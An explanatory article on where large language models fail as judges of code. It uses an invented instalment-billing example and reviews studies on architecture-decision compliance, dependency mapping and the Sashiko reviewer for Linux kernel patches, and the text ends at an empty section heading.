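# Where large language models fail when judging code: unwritten knowledge, dependencies across modules and domain rules

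## What a judgement about code depends on

A code judgement is a verdict on existing code, such as that a function is correct, that it contains a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit), that it follows the design its developers agreed on, or that a reported problem is worth someone's time. Programmers have long judged one another's code this way, and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. Research on LLMs as judges of code is recent. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found one study from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first months of 2025. Of those 42 studies, 27 dealt with newly generated code and only five with patches (changes to code already in use).

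He and colleagues define a language model judge as a function that takes an item to evaluate, the criteria (such as correctness or readability), the type of evaluation (scoring one item, comparing two or ranking several) and, optionally, a reference such as a working implementation. It returns a result and sometimes an explanation and suggestions. The definition has no separate input for the rest of the program or the habits of the team that maintains it. Whoever builds the judge has to supply these along with the item, and can do so only if they are written down somewhere.

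### Where LLMs judge code now

Language models judge code most visibly in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that somebody reviews before they go in. By October 2026, AI agents were starting 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's shared code, according to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026). *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes the queue of unreviewed changes as the new constraint on software teams. Claude Ship is a set of agents from the AI company Anthropic that review these changes. GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot, already accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site in March 2026, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

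LLMs are also used in vulnerability audits. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes the security firm Forescout's audit of ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Conventional scanners flagged suspicious patterns. Agents built on Claude models then judged whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, and a last stage tried to run the software and trigger the flaw. LLMs are also used for the second step alone, sorting a scanner's warnings into real bugs and false alarms. Another use is checking whether code still follows the design decisions its developers recorded.

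GitHub's AI Scan looks for vulnerabilities in languages that CodeQL, the company's conventional analyser, does not cover. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), its findings appear next to CodeQL's but are advisory and cannot block a merge.

### A division by a configured value

Take an invented online shop that lets customers pay in instalments. A setting, `instalment_count`, holds the number of payments, and a function in the billing module works out the size of each one:

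```python
# billing.py
def instalment(total_cents, count):
    return total_cents // count
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder. If `count` is zero, the program crashes, so whether the function is correct depends on whether a zero can reach the division.

Sometimes the text in view is enough. Had the function opened with a line that rejects any count below one, a reader could pass the division without opening another file. Had the line above the division set `count` to zero, the reader could fail it just as quickly. The function as printed has neither, so the answer lies elsewhere. It may lie in the module that calls the function:

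```python
# checkout.py
count = settings.read("instalment_count")
if count < 1:
    count = 1
show_price(instalment(total_cents, count))
```

If this is the only caller, no zero reaches the division. A reviewer who sees only `billing.py` cannot know this and may wrongly warn about division by zero. A reviewer can just as easily miss a real bug. If somebody deletes the two guard lines from `checkout.py` without changing `billing.py`, the function in `billing.py` can now crash the shop.

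Suppose there is also a nightly job, `reminders.py`, which reads the setting and passes it to `instalment` without checking it. It has run for years without trouble because the team has a rule that only the admin service may write `instalment_count`, and the admin service refuses zero. The rule isn't written in any file, and new colleagues learn it when someone objects to their first attempt to write the setting another way. A reader who doesn't know the rule would think `reminders.py` has a bug. Someone who knows it would worry instead about a maintenance script that writes the setting directly. Each line of such a script looks harmless, but the script bypasses the only protection the nightly job had.

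The judgement also depends on business rules that nobody can work out from the Python. Suppose the lender behind the shop offers plans of 3, 6 or 12 payments. A count of 5 divides without error but produces a price for a plan that does not exist. Or suppose the lender's data format uses 0 to mean "pay everything now". Then zero is a legitimate value, the admin service is wrong to refuse it, and the code that does the division has to handle it.

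The guard in `checkout.py` is a cross-module dependency, meaning a fact in one part of a program that determines whether code in another part is correct. The rule about the admin service is unwritten project knowledge, which covers the rules, conventions and design intentions that developers rely on but that aren't in any file the model can read. The lender's list of plans is a domain constraint, a rule that follows from the software's purpose. These three categories come from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026).

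The three kinds of information overlap somewhat. If a team writes its rule in a README file, the rule is no longer unwritten and a model can look it up. The admin service's rejection of zero is also code, but in another program. The kinds are still worth separating because a judge would get each from a different place. A program can fetch the other module, but somebody has to ask the team about its rule. The lender's plans are probably in a contract that no programmer ever put in the repository.

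Cross-module cases almost the same as this one occur in practice. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an example from GitHub in which one AI reviewer warned that the app would crash whenever it looked up a product that did not exist. Code in another file, outside the proposed change, already handled that case, so Copilot had reason to discard the warning. Unwritten knowledge and domain rules are often not recorded in any file. GitHub lists a team's "unwritten preferences" among the things its reviewer still has to learn, and elsewhere advises teams to rely on other developers for "code architecture and consistency with business goals".

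### What static analysis can settle

Static analysis, the older way of having a machine judge code, uses fixed algorithms to examine a program without running it. A typical analyser starts with a call graph, a map of which function calls which. The shop's graph has two arrows into `instalment`, one from `checkout.py` and one from `reminders.py`. The analyser then follows values along those arrows, here from the settings store into `count` and on to the division. Security tools do the same for data that an outsider controls. *Exploring Code Analysis* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard case, in which a user's input passes through assignments and function calls into a database query. The analyser marks the input as tainted and tracks it until it reaches the query or some step cleans it. The route from an untrusted input to a sensitive operation is called a value flow.

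Code is hard to analyse because one piece of code has many possible runs. If a program sets a pointer to `a` when some condition holds and to `b` otherwise, the pointer has one target in any single run, but the analyser has to record both. This is called over-approximation, and *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Vardoulakis and colleagues, 2015) notes that the result also models behaviour that never occurs in any execution. Some over-approximation is unavoidable, because the logician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can answer every interesting question about the behaviour of every program.

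The shop example shows how a false alarm arises. Suppose an analyser tracks only which values `count` can take. The setting comes from outside the program, so `count` could be anything after the read. The code in `checkout.py` then branches. If the guard fires, `count` is 1. If it does not, `count` keeps the value from the settings store, and an analyser that takes the condition into account can record that this value is at least 1. Joining the branches gives "at least 1", so the division is safe for this caller. A simpler analyser that ignores the condition joins "1" with "anything", gets "anything", and reports a division by zero that cannot happen.

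Precision multiplies the analyser's work. Twenty independent if-statements in a row make 2²⁰ paths, a little over a million, and treating every caller separately multiplies that again. Tools meant for millions of lines therefore merge paths and callers. If the analyser merges the shop's two callers, it produces one warning on the division line for both the guarded and the unguarded call, and a developer has to work out which call it concerns.

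In exchange, a sound analysis offers something no LLM does. It covers every possible execution, so that "no error" is a guarantee under the analysis's stated assumptions. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, define soundness for bug finders as the ability to detect all possible errors of a certain class. The guarantee stops at the edge of the class, and it puts no limit on false alarms. (Readers who go to the literature should know that the word flips: Smaragdakis (2016) points out that a sound dynamic analysis, one that runs the program, is usually one that warns only of true bugs.)

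Full soundness is also rarer than the theory suggests. *In Defense of Soundiness* notes that unsoundness is everywhere in practical whole-program tools that claim precision and scale. Smaragdakis, who co-wrote it, names the language features usually responsible, including reflection, where a program picks at run time which code to call, and `eval`, which runs text as code. If the shop starts its nightly job by looking up a name in a configuration file, the call graph may lack the arrow from `reminders.py`, and the tool may therefore miss the unguarded division. Other gaps are deliberate. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2015) describes designers who give up soundness for speed, more automation and fewer false alarms.

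A good analyser can settle the cases where the deciding fact is in the function. It can also settle the case of the guard in `checkout.py` if it has the whole program and takes conditions into account. It cannot settle `reminders.py`. It can list every line in the repository that writes `instalment_count`, but it has no access to writers outside the repository and cannot distinguish permitted writers from forbidden ones. If a developer adds the assumption that the setting is never zero, the analyser will prove the division safe, but the proof holds only if the assumption is true. The analyser will not warn about a count of 5, because dividing by five is well defined. The count is easy to check once someone writes down that it must be 3, 6 or 12.

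LLMs can at least read a comment or a contract, so it makes sense to combine them with such tools. They are much less reliable at the tracing itself. Ma and colleagues, in a version of their paper revised to include models up to GPT-5, tested 21 LLMs on nine analysis tasks. The best models parsed the structure of code well, scoring above 90% on syntax trees. On tracing data dependencies and taint, F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the project. Ma and colleagues consider the pattern fundamental because it recurs across model families. That seems too strong, because every model they tested dates from 2025 or earlier, and agreement among models of one period is weak evidence about later ones.

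### Counting the errors

A judge of code can miss a real defect or raise a false alarm by reporting sound code as faulty. The usual terms, false negative and false positive, are confusing here because their meaning depends on the question. Rejecting sound code is a false negative if the question is "is this code correct?" but a false positive if the question is "is this code vulnerable?"

Recall is the share of real defects that the judge reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real defects. Suppose a test set of 100 functions contains 20 faulty ones, their repaired versions, and 60 unrelated functions without defects. Four hypothetical judges might perform as follows.

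| Judge | Defects reported (of 20) | Missed defects | False alarms (of 80) | Recall | Precision | Pairs right (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the code | 15 | 5 | 10 | 75% | 60% | 9 |
| Flags everything | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| Tosses a coin (average) | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 20% | 5 |

The judge that passes everything gets 80 of its 100 verdicts right, so accuracy is a poor guide when most code is sound. The judge that flags everything has perfect recall. A researcher who starts from a database of known bugs might test only the 20 faulty functions. On that set, flagging everything scores 20 out of 20, while the judge that reads the code scores 15. Precision no longer helps tell the judges apart, because every report is correct when the set contains no sound code, and even the coin scores 100%.

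A paired test prevents this. The judge is given a faulty function and its repaired version, and gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so a judge that flags everything or passes everything scores zero. The first judge in the table drops to 9 pairs because six of its ten false alarms were on repaired versions of functions it had rightly flagged. Since it gave the same verdict before and after those six repairs, the fault is very unlikely to be why it flagged the faulty versions.

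Paired tests also show when a judge lacks information it needs. In the shop, the fix for a crash may be only the two guard lines in `checkout.py`. The text of `instalment` is then identical in both halves of the pair, so a judge that sees only that function and always gives the same answer for the same text must get one half wrong, however capable it is.

Unlike recall, precision depends on how common defects are. Suppose the same 20 faulty functions were among 1,000 functions instead of 100, and the first judge's error rates stayed the same. It would still find 15 defects, but it would raise about 122 false alarms, and its precision would fall from 60% to about 11%. Precision measured on a test set where half the code is faulty is therefore a poor guide to precision in a codebase where bugs are rare.

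On ReviewBench, a set of 219 proposed changes to open-source projects, Pogorelec reports that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model set-up. In wider use, 75% of the comments from Copilot's middle tier pointed to real issues. GitHub estimates that this tier catches 61% of issues and the most thorough tier 67%. Recall on live code can only be estimated, because nobody has a full list of the defects. Recall in the Forescout audit is unknown, but weak precision clearly added to the work of validation. Help Net Security reports that testing and review confirmed 99 of 312 distinct candidates, a little under a third. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate, including the false ones.

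## Checking code against recorded architecture decisions

Some software teams write down rules like the shop's rule about its admin service in a standard form called an architecture decision record (ADR). Michael Nygard coined the term in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He was concerned that newcomers who don't know the reasons for a puzzling old decision can only accept or change it blindly.

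A record covers one decision in a page or two. It has a title, the context that forced the decision, the decision itself, its status and its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. The shop's record might look like this:

```markdown
# ADR 14: Only the admin service writes payment settings

Status: Accepted

Context: Several programs read instalment_count. A zero crashes
billing, and a check in every program is easy to forget.

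Decision: We will change payment settings only through the admin
service, which refuses invalid values.

Consequences: Other programs can use the settings unchecked.
Maintenance scripts must go through the admin service.
```

Teams usually keep architecture decision records next to the code. According to *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), nobody should edit a record once the team has accepted it. A team that changes its mind writes a new record and marks the old one "superseded", so a repository can hold records that contradict one another. One template, explained on ozimmer.ch (2022), has an optional section on how the team will check that the code complies. Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues found in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* that few projects on GitHub keep such records, although the number grows every year.

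### Five snippets and three possible verdicts

In February 2026 Su and colleagues reported a test of whether language models can tell when code violates a recorded architecture decision. They expected the models to struggle with unwritten knowledge, dependencies across modules and domain constraints. They hoped that a list of failures would help people build hybrid designs that combine an LLM with static analysis.

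The sample came from the 921 repositories that Buchgeher and colleagues had collected. It included only large, active repositories, with more than about 28,700 lines of code and 1,184 commits, and only decision records that followed a known template and were still where that earlier study had found them. That left 980 records in 109 repositories. These records are tidier than average, which probably helped the models.

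The model Marco-o1 split the records into 1,471 single decisions, since one file can contain several. The researchers removed decisions whose status showed that the team had rejected, replaced or not yet adopted them, which left 1,317. They removed those marked "Draft" but counted "Proposed" and "WIP" (work in progress) as accepted, even though a team may not have written any code yet for a decision it has only proposed.

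Most repositories were too long for the models to read whole, so a program picked out the parts that looked relevant. It converted the code and the decision into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and selected the five code snippets closest to the decision. Marco-o1 then read the decision, its context and consequences, and the five snippets, and chose one of three verdicts:

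- "Compliant" required clear, direct evidence that the code follows the decision.
- "Not compliant" covered code that contradicts the decision, but also the case where none of the snippets shows any trace of it.
- "Code is insufficient to answer" was for decisions that code cannot reflect, such as those about cost or how a team works.

ADR 14 would be a hard case for this pipeline. The closest snippets would probably come from the admin service and the checkout page, which use the same words as the record. A maintenance script containing `UPDATE config SET val = 0 WHERE id = 31` shares almost no words with the record and could easily miss the top five. The judge would then receive the admin service code that refuses bad values, but not the script that breaks the rule, and would answer "compliant". Conversely, if all five snippets were about something else, the instructions would require "not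 compliant", even if every program in the shop obeyed the rule.

"Only the admin service may write this" is a claim about all the code, so five snippets can reveal a violation but cannot show that there are none. Su and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on retrieval and write that improving it may help more than further work on the prompts.

### How often the models were right

Three more models, Mistral-Nemo, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, checked Marco-o1's work. Each received the same material plus Marco-o1's verdict and reasoning, stated whether it agreed, and gave its own verdict. On average, two of the four models gave the same verdict on 83.3% of decisions, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.724, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

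Su and colleagues treat this agreement as a sign of reliability, but the checkers had read Marco-o1's answer before giving their own, so some of the agreement may only reflect its influence. The researchers also break the agreement down by verdict (0.487 for "compliant", 0.189 for "not compliant", 0.157 for "insufficient") and conclude that the models diverge on the last two. But these three numbers are contributions to the overall 0.833, and a rarer verdict will contribute less even when the models agree on it.

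The accuracy figures come from a sample of 305 decisions that human experts checked. The published rates are precise enough to recover the counts behind them:

| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | "Compliant" recognised (of 179) | "Not compliant" recognised (of 65) | "Insufficient" recognised (of 61) | Wrongly called compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 (7.6) | 0.911 | 179 | 57 | 42 | 20 |
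| Qwen3 (14.8) | 0.904 | 175 | 60 | 41 | 13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12.2) | 0.852 | 171 | 50 | 39 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.829 | 142 | 55 | 56 | 3 |

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. A judge that always answered "compliant" would score 0.587 here, and all four models did much better.

In 20 of its 27 errors, Marco-o1 wrongly judged code compliant. Five of these cases were violations, and the other 15 were "insufficient" cases, where the code could not settle whether the decision had been followed. In the remaining seven errors, it reported four "insufficient" cases as violations and labelled three violations "insufficient". It never reported compliant code as a violation.

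Llama showed the opposite pattern. It answered "insufficient" 97 times and was wrong in 41 of them, but when it called something compliant it was right 142 times out of 145. Su and colleagues write that all the models had low recall on "insufficient", but their own table shows a recall of 0.918 for Llama, whose weakness was its precision of 0.577. Llama was the least accurate of the four models, but a team that worries mainly about missed violations might reasonably prefer it.

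A bigger problem is that the experts judged correctness from the same input as the models. If the shop's maintenance script was not among the five snippets, an expert would pass ADR 14 just as Marco-o1 did, and the study would count the model's answer as correct. An accuracy of 0.911 therefore measures how well a model judges the snippets it gets, and the share of violations it would find in a whole repository is unknown. The experts also saw the models' reasons while deciding which answers were right, which may have biased their labels towards the models' answers.

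### The 92 misjudged decisions

At least one model was wrong on 92 of the 305 decisions. Su and colleagues sorted these by the type of decision:

| Type of decision | Cases | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and deployment | 39 | Cloud set-up, containers, automated builds |
| Principle or intent | 24 | Broad guidelines, such as how to structure tests |
| System and module interaction | 16 | Data flow and communication between components |
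| Logic or conditions | 9 | Rules with several branches or version limits |
| Context-dependent | 4 | Behaviour visible only when the program runs |

They also sorted the cases by cause. In 41 cases, a model misread the decision or its logic, for example by treating a partly followed decision as fully followed. In 26, the code did not contain the information needed. In 17, a model lacked technical knowledge, such as how a deployment tool works, and in 8, a model made an assumption that nothing in the code supported.

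This only partly matches the predictions in the study. Interactions between modules account for 16 cases, about a sixth. The "domain" knowledge that the models lacked concerned versions and deployment tools, and no category covers business rules. The most common cause, misreading, was not among the three expected difficulties. Static analysis would not obviously help with it, because the text that the models misread is English. The study also could not test unwritten knowledge, such as the unrecorded rules that Linux kernel reviewers apply, because every decision in it came from a written record.

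The breakdown also mostly reflects the checkers' errors. Marco-o1, the main judge, erred in only 27 cases, so in at least 65 of the 92 it was right and one or more checkers were wrong. Llama alone was wrong 52 times, largely because it was too cautious, as described above. A different set of checkers could have produced quite different proportions.

The first table gives shares of errors, and the study does not report how many of the 305 decisions were about infrastructure, so the table does not show whether models are worst at those decisions. If about 129 were about infrastructure, the models' error rate on them was 30%, the same as on the other decisions, but if only 60 were, it was 65%.

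The models may also have lacked the files needed to settle these cases. The researchers indexed source code in common programming languages, identified by file extensions such as `.py` and `.java`. Many of these decisions involve Docker, Kubernetes or Terraform, and the instructions for those tools are mostly in other kinds of files. A model can't verify such a decision without those files, even if its training covered Kubernetes thoroughly.

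Missing files are probably only part of the explanation. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) examined LLM audits of the configuration files that define how GitHub builds and tests a project. The configuration itself was under review, but the models still disagreed in systematic ways, with some over-reporting certain kinds of problem. Even after a stronger model had tried to resolve the disagreements, 424 cases (43%) needed a manual check.

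### Stronger models that choose what to read

All four of Su and colleagues' models are small by current standards, so the 2026 error rates may not carry over to larger models. *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (2025) provides weak evidence that size matters, based on five runs per model in which the models wrote code but didn't judge it. It asked them to keep business logic separate from database code, then added a request for faster code that gave them a reason to break the rule. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters broke it in 80% of runs, Claude 4.5 in 20% and GPT-5.1 in none.

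*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tested six stronger models on working out how the parts of a program relate, the step that Su and colleagues had left to text similarity. A generator builds Python projects of 27 to 30 files with known dependencies and uninformative file names such as `mod_a.py`. The model can take 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a word. After every three actions, it must write down its current map of the project, including any design rules it has found.

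The share of real dependencies in the final maps varied greatly by kind:

| Kind of dependency | Share of all | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best of four Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import statement | 67% | 69% | 56% | 47% |
| Call from one module to another at run time | 17% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Connection through a configuration file | 9% | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Data passed between modules | 7% | 31% | 0% | 50% |

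The two leading models found every connection that ran through a configuration file, as did a simple program that reads configuration files first. Programs that only follow imports found none of them. Scores for run-time calls were very low, but a model got no credit if it named the right function instead of the file containing it. The models also opened only 11 to 15 files on average, so some dependencies were in files they hadn't opened.

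Sapunov also measured how much the choice of files mattered. With files picked for their many connections, GPT-5.3-Codex's F1 score rose from 0.676 to 0.737 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.469 to 0.641. This supports the suspicion that five badly chosen snippets can lead a model to the wrong judgement. Showing the models the whole project gave Gemini its best score (0.696) but lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's to 0.457, perhaps because the volume of text hid the connections.

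Each project also contained 15 or 16 planted design rules, such as a ban on one module importing another. Under lenient scoring, Claude reached an F1 of 0.778 on these rules and GPT-5.3-Codex reached 0.739. Every model had scored zero with an earlier prompt because it did not explain the fields of the answer form. Unclear instructions could also have caused some of the 41 misreadings in Su and colleagues' study, where the instructions make a subtle distinction between "no evidence" and "insufficient".

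Sapunov states that these results are preliminary, with one run per model and project and a single style of generated program. They also concern mapping code rather than judging it. Still, they weaken the idea that language models cannot trace dependencies across modules, since the better models traced some kinds completely, though they traced others hardly at all.

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does test LLMs' verdicts, using design rules extracted from old code-review discussions. One rule, from the web framework Django, is that a locking function should catch only one specific kind of error. Three LLMs independently judged whether a patch satisfied a rule, violated it or fell outside it, and the majority decided. Human experts agreed with the resulting verdicts in 80.8% of a sample. At least two of the three models agreed 95% of the time, but three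 models choosing among the three verdicts at random would do so 78% of the time.

Yu and colleagues also gave coding agents the relevant rules and asked them to revise their patches. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that broke at least one rule fell from 37% to 31%. Written guidance made a larger difference in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), where Sonnet 4.6's score for respecting design constraints rose from 3 to 8 out of 10 when its instructions described the architecture, with three trials per condition. Both results suggest that recording decisions is worthwhile, but the first also suggests that someone still has to check whether the code follows them.

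### Letting an ordinary program check the rule

A program can check some architecture decisions without a model's verdict. *ContextCov* (2026) divides the architecture rules in coding agents' instruction files into two groups. Rules about which layer may depend on which can be checked by building a dependency graph. Other rules require a judgement about intent. For example, a rule in the code editor VS Code forbids components from directly using one another's storage keys, and an import graph would not reveal a violation. ContextCov gives such rules to an LLM and presents the result as a "possible" violation.

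Ghimire and Damian (2026) applied the first approach to real projects in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* They searched the same kind of instruction files for dependency rules, such as "Do not import `encoding/json` in business code". Claude Opus 5.5 picked out the rules and translated each into a structured form that lists the folders it covers, the exceptions and the forbidden imports. An ordinary program then checked the import statements in the covered files against each rule, and people reviewed the results. Because the program reads every covered file, it can confirm an "only X may do Y" rule about imports, which a check of five snippets cannot do.

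The method could check only 176 of the 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule, which gave 184 separate rules in 115 projects. The program flagged 51 rules as already broken on the day they were written, and human reviewers confirmed 33. In 15 of the 18 rejected cases, the structured form did not match the sentence or left out an exception. Su and colleagues' models also misread rules, but here the misreading happened when the sentences were translated into structured form. The program also missed a violation in five of 40 sampled rules that it had passed.

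Ghimire and Damian also used LLMs as checkers. Two sessions labelled each case without seeing each other's answers, and had to cite evidence such as a file and line. On rules that the program had passed, the sessions at first agreed on 78% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.39. The researchers found that their guidelines did not cover code that loads at run time or dependencies declared only in build files. After they added rules for both, agreement rose to 95%.

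Their main finding is that in 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. The ban on `encoding/json` had 107 counterexamples on the day it appeared. The teams seem to have written down the architecture they wanted, often while moving away from an old library. Decision records can also describe a goal the team hasn't reached, especially those with the status "Proposed". A judge that marks such code "not compliant" is correct, but the developer also needs to know whether someone has just broken the rule or the team has yet to carry it out. Telling these apart requires the project's history, which Su and colleagues' models did not have.

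## Reviewing Linux kernel patches with knowledge nobody had written down

Reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, apply many rules that are not in any decision record. Contributors send patches to public mailing lists, and the maintainers of each subsystem, such as memory management, networking or storage, decide which to accept. Over the years, maintainers learn to object to problems such as a function that runs without the right lock or an object that is never freed.

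By December 2025 the kernel developer Chris Mason had assembled a set of review prompts, text files that a language model reads before it reviews a patch. Mason (2026), in *Re: Follow-up on Linux-kernel code accessibility*, quotes an exchange about them. Julia Lawall had wished for a machine-checkable way to document the invariants that developers carry in their heads, meaning the conditions that must always hold for the code to work. Ted Ts'o, another kernel developer, replied that Mason's prompts recorded some invariants "not otherwise covered in the kernel documentation". Mason had written the prompts for Anthropic's Claude, but Ts'o and others had used them successfully with Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.

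Ts'o suggested moving the prompts into the kernel's source code, so that each kernel version would include the rules that applied to it. Mason agreed. He had just removed most of the instructions on how to conduct a review and was concentrating on how the kernel works.

### A rule about two locks

Besides general instructions, the prompts include guides to individual subsystems. Six of these guides deal with memory management, including `mm-vma.md`, which covers virtual memory areas (VMAs). A VMA is the kernel's record of one continuous stretch of a program's memory, including where it starts and ends. Several threads can use the same record at once, so the kernel protects it with locks. Many threads can hold a lock for reading at once, but a thread that holds it for writing keeps all others from holding it.

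The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Addresses* describes a lock called `mmap_lock` that covers a program's whole address space. Each VMA also has a lock of its own. The kernel needs both because programs constantly touch memory that it has not filled in yet, and every such "page fault" would otherwise have to queue for the one big lock. The code that handles a page fault can usually take just the read lock of the VMA concerned. Anyone who changes a VMA must therefore hold both locks for writing. This simplified patch breaks the rule:

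```c
mmap_write_lock(mm);
vma->vm_end = new_end;
mmap_write_unlock(mm);
```

The patch locks the entire address space before it changes anything, but it never takes the VMA's own lock. A page fault in another thread may be relying on that lock and can read the record in the middle of the change. Calling `vma_start_write(vma)` before the assignment fixes this.

The repaired version contains no code to release the second lock because the kernel releases it automatically when the thread releases `mmap_lock`. A reviewer who does not know these rules could miss the defect in the original patch and then wrongly report the missing release as a bug in the repaired version.

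### How unwritten the rules were

Rules like this one were partly written down but hard to find. In November 2024 the memory-management developer Lorenzo Stoakes proposed a proper description of VMA locking. He called the subject "complicated and confusing", and in *Re: docs/mm: add VMA locks documentation* (Stoakes, 2024) he mentioned "disparate comments scattered around the place". The official documentation now covers these locks, so a model can look up the rules, at least for this part of the kernel.

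In April 2026 Mason added that the subsystem guides "are mostly AI generated", which Stoakes had not known (Mason 2026, *Re: Introduce Sashiko*). Unless Mason supplied a rule himself, the model must have worked it out from code, comments, old patches and discussions, either while writing the guide or during its training. Much of the knowledge was therefore already available, but scattered across these sources. A guide still helps because the reviewing model doesn't have to piece the rules together again for every patch, and because the guide includes rules the model might not have looked for.

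Some guides are more likely to contain unwritten knowledge. Mason reports that maintainers contributed the guides for the scheduler, which shares out processor time, and for the network file system NFS. Maintainers of two other subsystems reviewed the details in their guides.

A generated guide can also be wrong. An error in a guide is more damaging than one in a single review, since every later review of that subsystem may repeat it. In the January discussion, Stoakes warned that adding subtly wrong invariants is worse than having no such documentation, and suggested that expert maintainers sign off on each one. Mason agreed, and said that where a subsystem's maintainers took no interest, he would include only obviously correct details or not run reviews at all.

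So much stayed unrecorded partly because few people will do the work of recording it. Corbet (2026), in *Development tools*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, observes that almost everyone likes the idea of precise specifications but very few will write and maintain them. His example is a framework by Sasha Levin that adds machine-readable facts to the comments above a function, such as the allowed range of sizes for a memory request. Levin used language models for some of the writing, but Corbet points out that people still have to check the results for accuracy and keep them up to date.

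### Sashiko's eleven stages

Review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects more than the writing of code has, according to Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*. Sashiko is the reviewer that Roman Gushchin and his colleagues at Google built on top of Mason's prompts. It has reviewed every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list since its launch in March 2026, with Google paying for the computing. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* describes the stages in version 0.2.5:

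1. Work out the goal of the patch and look for flaws in the overall design.
2. Check that the code does what the commit message (the author's description of the change) claims.
3. Trace the order in which the code runs, looking for logic errors and unhandled failures.
4. Look for memory that the code never frees, frees twice or uses after freeing.
5. Check locks and other coordination between threads.
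6. Look for security flaws.
7. Review drivers as a hardware engineer would.
8. Merge duplicate concerns from the earlier stages.
9. Compare the remaining concerns with those that some stage considered and dismissed, and keep only the ones that survive a check against the code.
10. Verify what is left, remove false alarms and estimate severity.
11. Write the findings up as a polite email with comments next to the relevant lines.

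The faulty VMA patch shows why the ninth stage exists. The locking stage might report the missing VMA lock, while the stage that traces execution might find `mmap_write_lock` and dismiss the same problem. Sashiko then has to resolve the conflict from the code. Doing so correctly requires knowing that page faults can bypass `mmap_lock`. Without that knowledge, the check can just as easily discard the right answer.

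### What the bug counts measure

A patch that fixes an earlier mistake in the kernel usually carries a "Fixes:" tag naming the change that introduced it. Gushchin (2026) used these tags to collect 1,000 recent bugs without filtering them. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* reports that Sashiko found 53% of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A couple of months earlier, the figure had been in the low 30s. Gushchin credits improvements in the models, the review procedure and the subsystem prompts, but doesn't measure them separately, so it is unclear how much the prompts helped.

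The 1,000 bugs don't allow a fair comparison between Sashiko and human reviewers, because they were chosen by their "Fixes:" tags. A bug that a human reviewer catches never gets into the kernel and so never needs the tag. Human reviewers had therefore missed all 1,000, which the Linux Foundation takes to mean that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level. A set of bugs that Sashiko missed and people caught would give Sashiko a score of zero in the same way.

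The 53% is also a share of all the bugs tested, including some that Gushchin notes are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code, such as tricky build failures and performance problems. Sashiko's results also vary from run to run, so it may miss a bug in one run that it found in another.

The test does not measure the false alarm rate, because every change in the collection is known to be faulty. Gushchin asked for a vetted set of flawless changes to measure it on. His impression from checking reviews by hand was that Sashiko is "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicks. The Linux Foundation estimates from limited manual checks that the false alarm rate is well within 20%, with most false alarms in a grey zone.

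Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of memory-management work, pointed to a hit rate of about 60%. Stoakes objected that this figure counted reviews rather than individual comments (Exelbierd, 2026, *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*). The two rates can differ widely. If Sashiko writes ten reviews with four comments each, and six of the reviews contain one correct comment while the other four contain none, the hit rate per review is 60%, but only 6 of the 40 comments, or 15%, are correct.

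Exelbierd also found that most reviews covered only the code the patch changed, while those that went beyond it often did so several times. A comment on old code may describe a real bug, but it is a poor reason to reject the patch, and it leaves the contributor with a problem that somebody else created.

Gushchin's 53% is a share of known bugs and Morton's 60% is a share of reviews, so they cannot be combined into one score. The 53% was measured with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, and stronger models may well find more. In August 2026 the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski announced that networking reviews run several frontier models on each patch to filter out invented problems, according to Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. This should help when only one model reports a nonexistent bug, but it will help less when all of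 them lack knowledge of a rule, because they may then all make the same mistake.

### Large patches, trusted messages and missing manuals

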